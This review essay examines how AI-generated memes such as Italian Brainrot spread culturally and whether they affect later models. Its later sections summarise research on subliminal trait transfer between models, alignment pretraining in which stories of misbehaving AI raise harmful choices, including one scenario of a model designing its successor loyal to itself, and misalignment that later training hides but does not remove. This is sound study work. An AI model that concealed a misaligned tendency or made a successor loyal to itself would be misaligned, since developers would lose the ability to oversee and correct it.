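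The raters disagreed considerably, most of all about cultural fit, and their average scores ranged from 3.31 to 4.42. Adapting American memes for a Chinese audience worked better than the reverse. The researchers had removed offensive, political and mixed-language memes and low-quality images, which eliminated 45% of the American set but only 2.4% of the Chinese one. This filtering probably removed some of the most local jokes.

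Newer systems do better. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TransMeme*, divided the work among several models and used one to decide whether to keep a cultural reference, rephrase it or replace it with a local equivalent. People rated the results 4.1 out of 5 on average, against 3.1 for the best alternative the team tried. The remaining failures were mostly unfunny jokes or pictures that didn't match the words, and missing cultural knowledge was a smaller problem.

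Even a successful adaptation replaces one place's details with another's. Tung Tung Tung Sahur, by contrast, kept his Indonesian name and drumbeat as he spread. Adaptation can also rely on stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese memes use more animals and American ones more celebrities, and their system often replaces Western celebrities with animals. If many people used such a system, Chinese memes would become more like the average one.

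### More makers, and older pressures towards sameness

Cheap tools also let people make local work they otherwise wouldn't have made, as the Romanian Brainrot videos suggest. Dolezal and colleagues add that AI could help non-native speakers take part in online discussion and bring knowledge into languages that have little of it online, but they don't measure either effect.

The writing experiment allows a rough estimate of how far faster writing could offset the loss of local detail. Suggestions cut the average time Indian participants spent on a text from 278 seconds to 180, so they could write about 1.5 times as many in the same time. If they did, the number of texts with a particular local detail would not fall unless the share containing it fell by more than about 35%. If the share fell by less than that, a later model would have at least as many examples to learn from, but might produce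 the detail less readily because it would make up a smaller part of the whole.

Mass media pushed people towards the same subjects long before generators existed. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) say in *Narrowing the Horizon* that newspapers and broadcasters influenced which topics the public thought about, that search engines, recommendation systems and users' own posts later spread that influence more widely, and that a few large language models may now be concentrating it again. Because their argument is about which topics get attention, it doesn't show whether television erased more local detail than image generators do. It does mean researchers shouldn't treat the culture of 2021 as untouched by media influence.

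Convergence also happens without media companies or machines. In cultural evolution, the study of how ideas change as people copy them, an "attractor" is a form that copies tend to drift towards, often because it is easy to learn or remember. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups invented very similar systems of categories for unfamiliar things, although individuals began with different ideas. In other experiments, a minority version beat a more common one because it suited the way people think.

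A local motif can therefore survive even if it is rare. "Tung tung tung" is easy to remember in any language, which may have helped it spread. But stereotypes are memorable too, and Guilbeault and colleagues cite evidence that social media's shift to images and video has made stereotypes more prominent.

### Machine-made norms without retraining

A model's habits can spread from person to person even if no developer trains on its output. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) divide this process into generation, selection, uptake and persistence. Suppose a chatbot describes Diwali as a time of lights, sweets and family. A tourist board likes the description and prints it, a teacher copies it onto a worksheet, and pupils repeat it in their essays without using the chatbot themselves.

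The paper sets out a theory and illustrates it with other people's studies. By one estimate, language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Another study found that words typical of these models became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT appeared. These findings support the idea of uptake, but because they concern text and speech, they don't show that people have adopted a generator's way of picturing a place. Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that language changes constantly, so researchers have to estimate which changes would have happened anyway.

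This makes it harder to blame AI-made memes in the training data when a newer model gives generic results. The rewriting step in Urman and colleagues' audit would still have added chalets to Swiss prompts even if the image generator had learned only from human photographs. For language models, Peter and colleagues report that earlier studies most consistently attribute narrower output mainly to the later stages of training. Those stages are meant to make answers more helpful and less toxic, which already favours some answers over others.

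The social route can still lead to training data, because what people adopt and keep determines what later crawls contain. A later model could learn the chatbot's version of Diwali from the pupils' essays, which an AI-content filter isn't designed to remove because pupils wrote them.

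## What models learn: references, dispositions and values

A language model trained on a toy shop's listing for Tralalero Tralala may have learned a new reference, that the name belongs to a shark in trainers. It would take much more to change how the model reasons, what it prefers or whether it follows a harmful request. Researchers have studied these changes separately, and mostly with text.

### What models know about recent memes

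Image generators do badly on things that first appeared after their training data were collected. Li, Qin and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026, from sports kits to film posters (*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, 2026). Without a search agent, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 out of 100 and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1. When an agent first found a reference picture online, Nano Banana Pro's score rose to 58.9. The scores without search are well above zero partly because images also earn points for the rest of the scene.

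*World-To-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested image generation with 100 prompts, 20 of them about memes, such as "Doomer Doge staring at TikTok stock crash". A language model graded how well each picture matched its prompt. The generator OmniGen2 scored 75.5 on the whole set, compared with about 82 to 84 on two collections of ordinary prompts. With a system that rewrote prompts and looked up pictures, it reached 86.8. Missing knowledge probably explains only part of the gap, because many of the prompts deliberately combined two unrelated ideas.

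Other teams have tested whether models can explain a meme they are shown. In *MemeTrace*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 100 memes, some classic and some new. Experts from the team rated the reports 4.2 out of 5 for correctness, and 4.8 when an agent could search the web. GPT-4o scored high without search, but the reports also covered matters such as a meme's emotional impact, which a model can often judge without knowing the meme's origin.

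Local memes are harder for models to understand. In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and Kabir (2026) gave thirteen models 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English. A short note on the cultural background raised the average score for the models' explanations from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5. Without the note, closed commercial models failed mainly because they misidentified a person, character or reference. Jokes that depended on language or sound remained difficult even with the note. *MemeMind* (2026) similarly reports that understanding memes from games and animation depends on finding out who an obscure character is.

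None of these studies compares AI-made memes with human-made ones. Research on Italian Brainrot, including work by Dinu and colleagues, has examined the videos and their audiences. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models recognise or draw the characters by name.

### A test with names alone

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher would take several models from one developer, with training data that end at different dates, turn off web search, and ask each model to draw a character given only its name. Tralalero Tralala, a shark in blue trainers, dates from January 2025, so a model whose data end in 2024 can't know the character. The result would be clearest if that model drew an Italian folk singer and its successor drew the shark.

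The choice of character matters because some of the names describe the picture.

| Character | What the name gives away | What a model would need to have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bombardiro Crocodilo | A bomber and a crocodile | Very little |
| Ballerina Cappuccina | A dancer and coffee | That a cup replaces her head |
| Tung Tung Tung Sahur | A drumbeat and a Ramadan meal | A wooden figure with a face and limbs |
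| Tralalero Tralala | Almost nothing | A shark in trainers |
| Lirilì Larilà | Almost nothing | An elephant with a cactus for a body |

A good generator could draw a passable Bombardiro Crocodilo without having trained on one. The last two names are much better tests. Prompting with similar-sounding invented names would show how often a model draws a shark or an elephant by chance.

The researcher would also need a human-made meme of the same age that appears on about as many web pages. Suppose the newer model draws the human-made character correctly in 40 of 50 attempts and the AI-made character in 10 of 50, while the older model draws neither. Filters that remove AI-made images could explain the difference. If the newer model draws both equally well, either the filters missed the AI-made pictures or the model learned the character from drawings, toy photographs and text.

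With an open generator, the researcher could separate these routes by turning off prompt rewriting. If the shark disappeared, that would suggest the rewriting model had supplied it. With rewriting off, the language model that interprets the prompt could still contribute some knowledge.

Models can also pick up references from one another. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, analysed several developers who train on shared public data, their own private data and everyone's latest output. In their simplified mathematical model, each developer's model gradually takes on information from the others' private data. Their experiments with language models showed the same benefit, but the models also became more alike on tasks they shared. If these text results extend to images, a company with access to a platform's clips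 might pass a character on to rivals that can't collect those clips, because people post its generator's pictures elsewhere.

### Popular posts and "brain rot" in language models

A change in disposition is a change in how a model tends to respond, even on subjects absent from its new training data. In the best-known experiment on social media posts, reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four small language models on posts from Twitter, now X.

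The team defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered posts with fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Its control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second definition covered posts with superficial or sensational content, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait. GPT-4o-mini classified the posts for this definition, and its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

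For the first, engagement-based definition, the team trained each model on about 1.2 million tokens, of which 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% were junk. It then gave these models and the original ones brief instruction training. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B under this definition. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Share of junk | Science questions correct | Finding information in long texts | Risk from harmful requests | "Psychopathy" | "Agreeableness" |
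|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 75.6 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 75.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 66.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 64.3 |

Reasoning and long-text scores fell as the share of junk rose, though 20% junk made almost no difference compared with the control posts. When the model got science questions wrong, it had usually answered without reasoning first, perhaps because it had just trained on very short texts. Under the second definition, science accuracy fell when all the posts were junk but not when one-fifth were good.

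The personality scores warrant more caution because they move erratically. They come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts alone, which is about half of the total rise. Further training on any tweets, popular or not, seems to have disturbed this measure.

Popularity had an effect separate from length. When the team sorted posts by popularity alone, the gap in science accuracy between junk and control was 16.6 points, compared with 10 points when it sorted by length alone. This is relevant to memes, which are popular by definition, but popular tweets may also differ from ignored ones in subject and tone.

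Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by increasing the instruction training tenfold, to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below on long texts. More pretraining on clean web text helped less. Neither method fully repaired the damage, though a commercial developer's later training is far more extensive.

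The experiment used no images. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, so people probably wrote most of them. The study's "brain rot" is unrelated to the Italian characters. The study suggests that training heavily on short, popular text can harm a small language model. Pretraining corpora mix such posts with books, articles and code, and the 20% result gives some reason to expect a much weaker effect there. No one has tested whether pictures with short captions have a similar effect on an image generator.

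### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model might also acquire a preference from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers. They then train a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

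The shared base matters because the teacher and student start from identical internal settings. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set out the geometry. Treat the base model's settings as a point. The teacher lies a small distance ε from it in direction d, and training on the teacher's output moves the student from the same point by a step u. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

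|u|² − 2ε(u · d)

where u · d measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. If ε is 1, the step's length is 0.1 and u · d is 0.03, the change is 0.01 − 0.06, or −0.05, so the student has moved closer. It has moved towards everything that distinguishes the teacher from the base model, including the love of owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the step does point partly towards the teacher. The proof doesn't cover a student that starts from different settings.

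Later work found that the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared base, though transfer is usually much weaker without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small teacher and student models. When the two shared a base, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting settings and received their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few students gained far more.

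Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on a common shortcut, training a small add-on called an adapter instead of the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions placed before the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 13% without them.

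Feng and colleagues agree that adapters strengthen the effect but dispute that it is merely an artifact. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. More varied data strengthened the effect, and with far more of it, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Pretraining changes the whole model and uses enormous amounts of data, so experiments on this scale can't show whether the effect would occur there.

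### From numbers to pictures

A teacher model's preference can affect pictures even when the student trains only on numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 number lists each. They used a student as the part of Qwen-Image that interprets prompts and left the image network unchanged. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures with a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students whose teachers loved a colour or an art style changed the pictures by less than one point.

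Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more cat pictures, though the increase was smaller. In text, they named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as students of the cat-loving teacher (42%). The teacher's attitude did affect students' answers about the colour crimson. So students sometimes pick up only a tendency to bring up a topic, which is closer to a reference than a value. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that traits related to the teacher's often increase in students too, sometimes by more than the teacher's trait itself.

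Hatami and colleagues came closer to testing images. Their teacher and student models both received pictures of geometric shapes, and the teacher answered with numbers in a range that depended on how many shapes it counted. Students of a teacher that favoured one animal later picked that animal's photograph up to about 10 percentage points more often than comparison students did. But every student received the same pictures of shapes, so the numbers, not the pictures, must have carried the preference.

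Nobody appears to have tested whether AI-made pictures can carry a preference in this way, but there is some reason to think they could. Tang and colleagues found that in one family of models, how often each number appeared passed on 40% to 92% of the preference after they had shuffled away every other pattern. Pictures also have statistical patterns, such as the colour saturation that seemed to affect how many women a generator drew in Hu and colleagues' retraining experiment.

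But memes would be a poor way to pass traits from one model to another. In the number experiments, all of a student model's data came from one teacher model, whereas fans made Italian Brainrot with several generators. People also chose and edited the results, and platforms compressed them. A developer that trains a new model on pictures from its own earlier generator, as in some distillation, comes closer to the experimental conditions. Even then, the new model would probably have to start from the same weights as the old one for the effect to be strong.

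### Text about AI and how a model behaves

Pretraining text can influence a model more openly, by describing how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several language models that differed mainly in such text. They removed most writing about AI from one model's data. They added millions of invented articles, stories and papers to the data of two others, about 1% of the total, with AI systems behaving badly in one set and well in the other.

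Each model then chose between two possible actions in each of 4,174 situations. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often models chose the harmful action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
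| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples changed choices in situations the added documents didn't cover. Later training narrowed the differences. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples ended up choosing the harmful action less often than the ordinary one, possibly because later training could more easily correct behaviour the model had already learned. But the team found that some ways of adding bad examples left a lasting increase in harmful choices.

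These were small, text-only models, and choosing between two written options is a crude test of values. The documents were also closely targeted, with about 2,800 for each situation.

Whether this mechanism applies to a meme depends on the meme's subject. A caption or wiki page for a meme about a chatbot that lies to its owner could add slightly to what a model learns about how AI behaves, but one for a meme about a cactus-bodied elephant would not. The amounts of text also differ greatly. If each of the 346,000 short videos that used one Brainrot song had a 30-token caption, the captions would total about 10 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion. It is also unknown whether pictures of treacherous robots without explanatory text would change the behavior of a model that can interpret images.

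### Do later stages override what came before?

Many developers would answer that people with these worries overrate pretraining, because later training determines how a finished model behaves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this view from models with up to 110 billion parameters.

Researchers invented a world in which a model dispatches trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or choose the cheapest crew. Late in pretraining, they trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the process but made 164 of the examples (2%) favour the cheapest crew over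 the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

Stray web content would presumably be even easier to override than documents written for the purpose. In conversation, though, the model still recited the charter's rules and stated a preference for them about as often as before. In a related test, models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. This suggests that later training can change a model's behavior while leaving its knowledge largely intact. A model would therefore be more likely to retain a reference to Tralalero Tralala than any disposition it picked up from the same pages.

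The 164 examples covered the exact decision that the team tested. When no later example showed the model what to choose, the earlier documents did influence its choices. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly argues that later training may not remove a tendency that it never penalises. A developer will train a model to refuse harmful requests, but is unlikely to check which animal the model draws when a prompt leaves the choice open.

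Later training can also hide a tendency instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models to write insecure code, which made them misbehave in other ways too, and then trained them on harmless examples. The misbehaviour faded in standard tests but persisted when the instructions mentioned coding. The researchers caused the misbehaviour through deliberate fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that a few memes in pretraining could cause it.

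Later stages of training also change models in ways their developers may not have intended. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that the post-trained versions almost always matched people's behaviour less well, although the average difference was small.

All these experiments used language models or models that interpret images. The last stages of an image generator's training mostly reward appearance and fit to the prompt, so they would probably suppress a crude, overprocessed look learned from memes. They would not obviously break the link between a character's name and its picture, unless the developer blocks the character for legal reasons.
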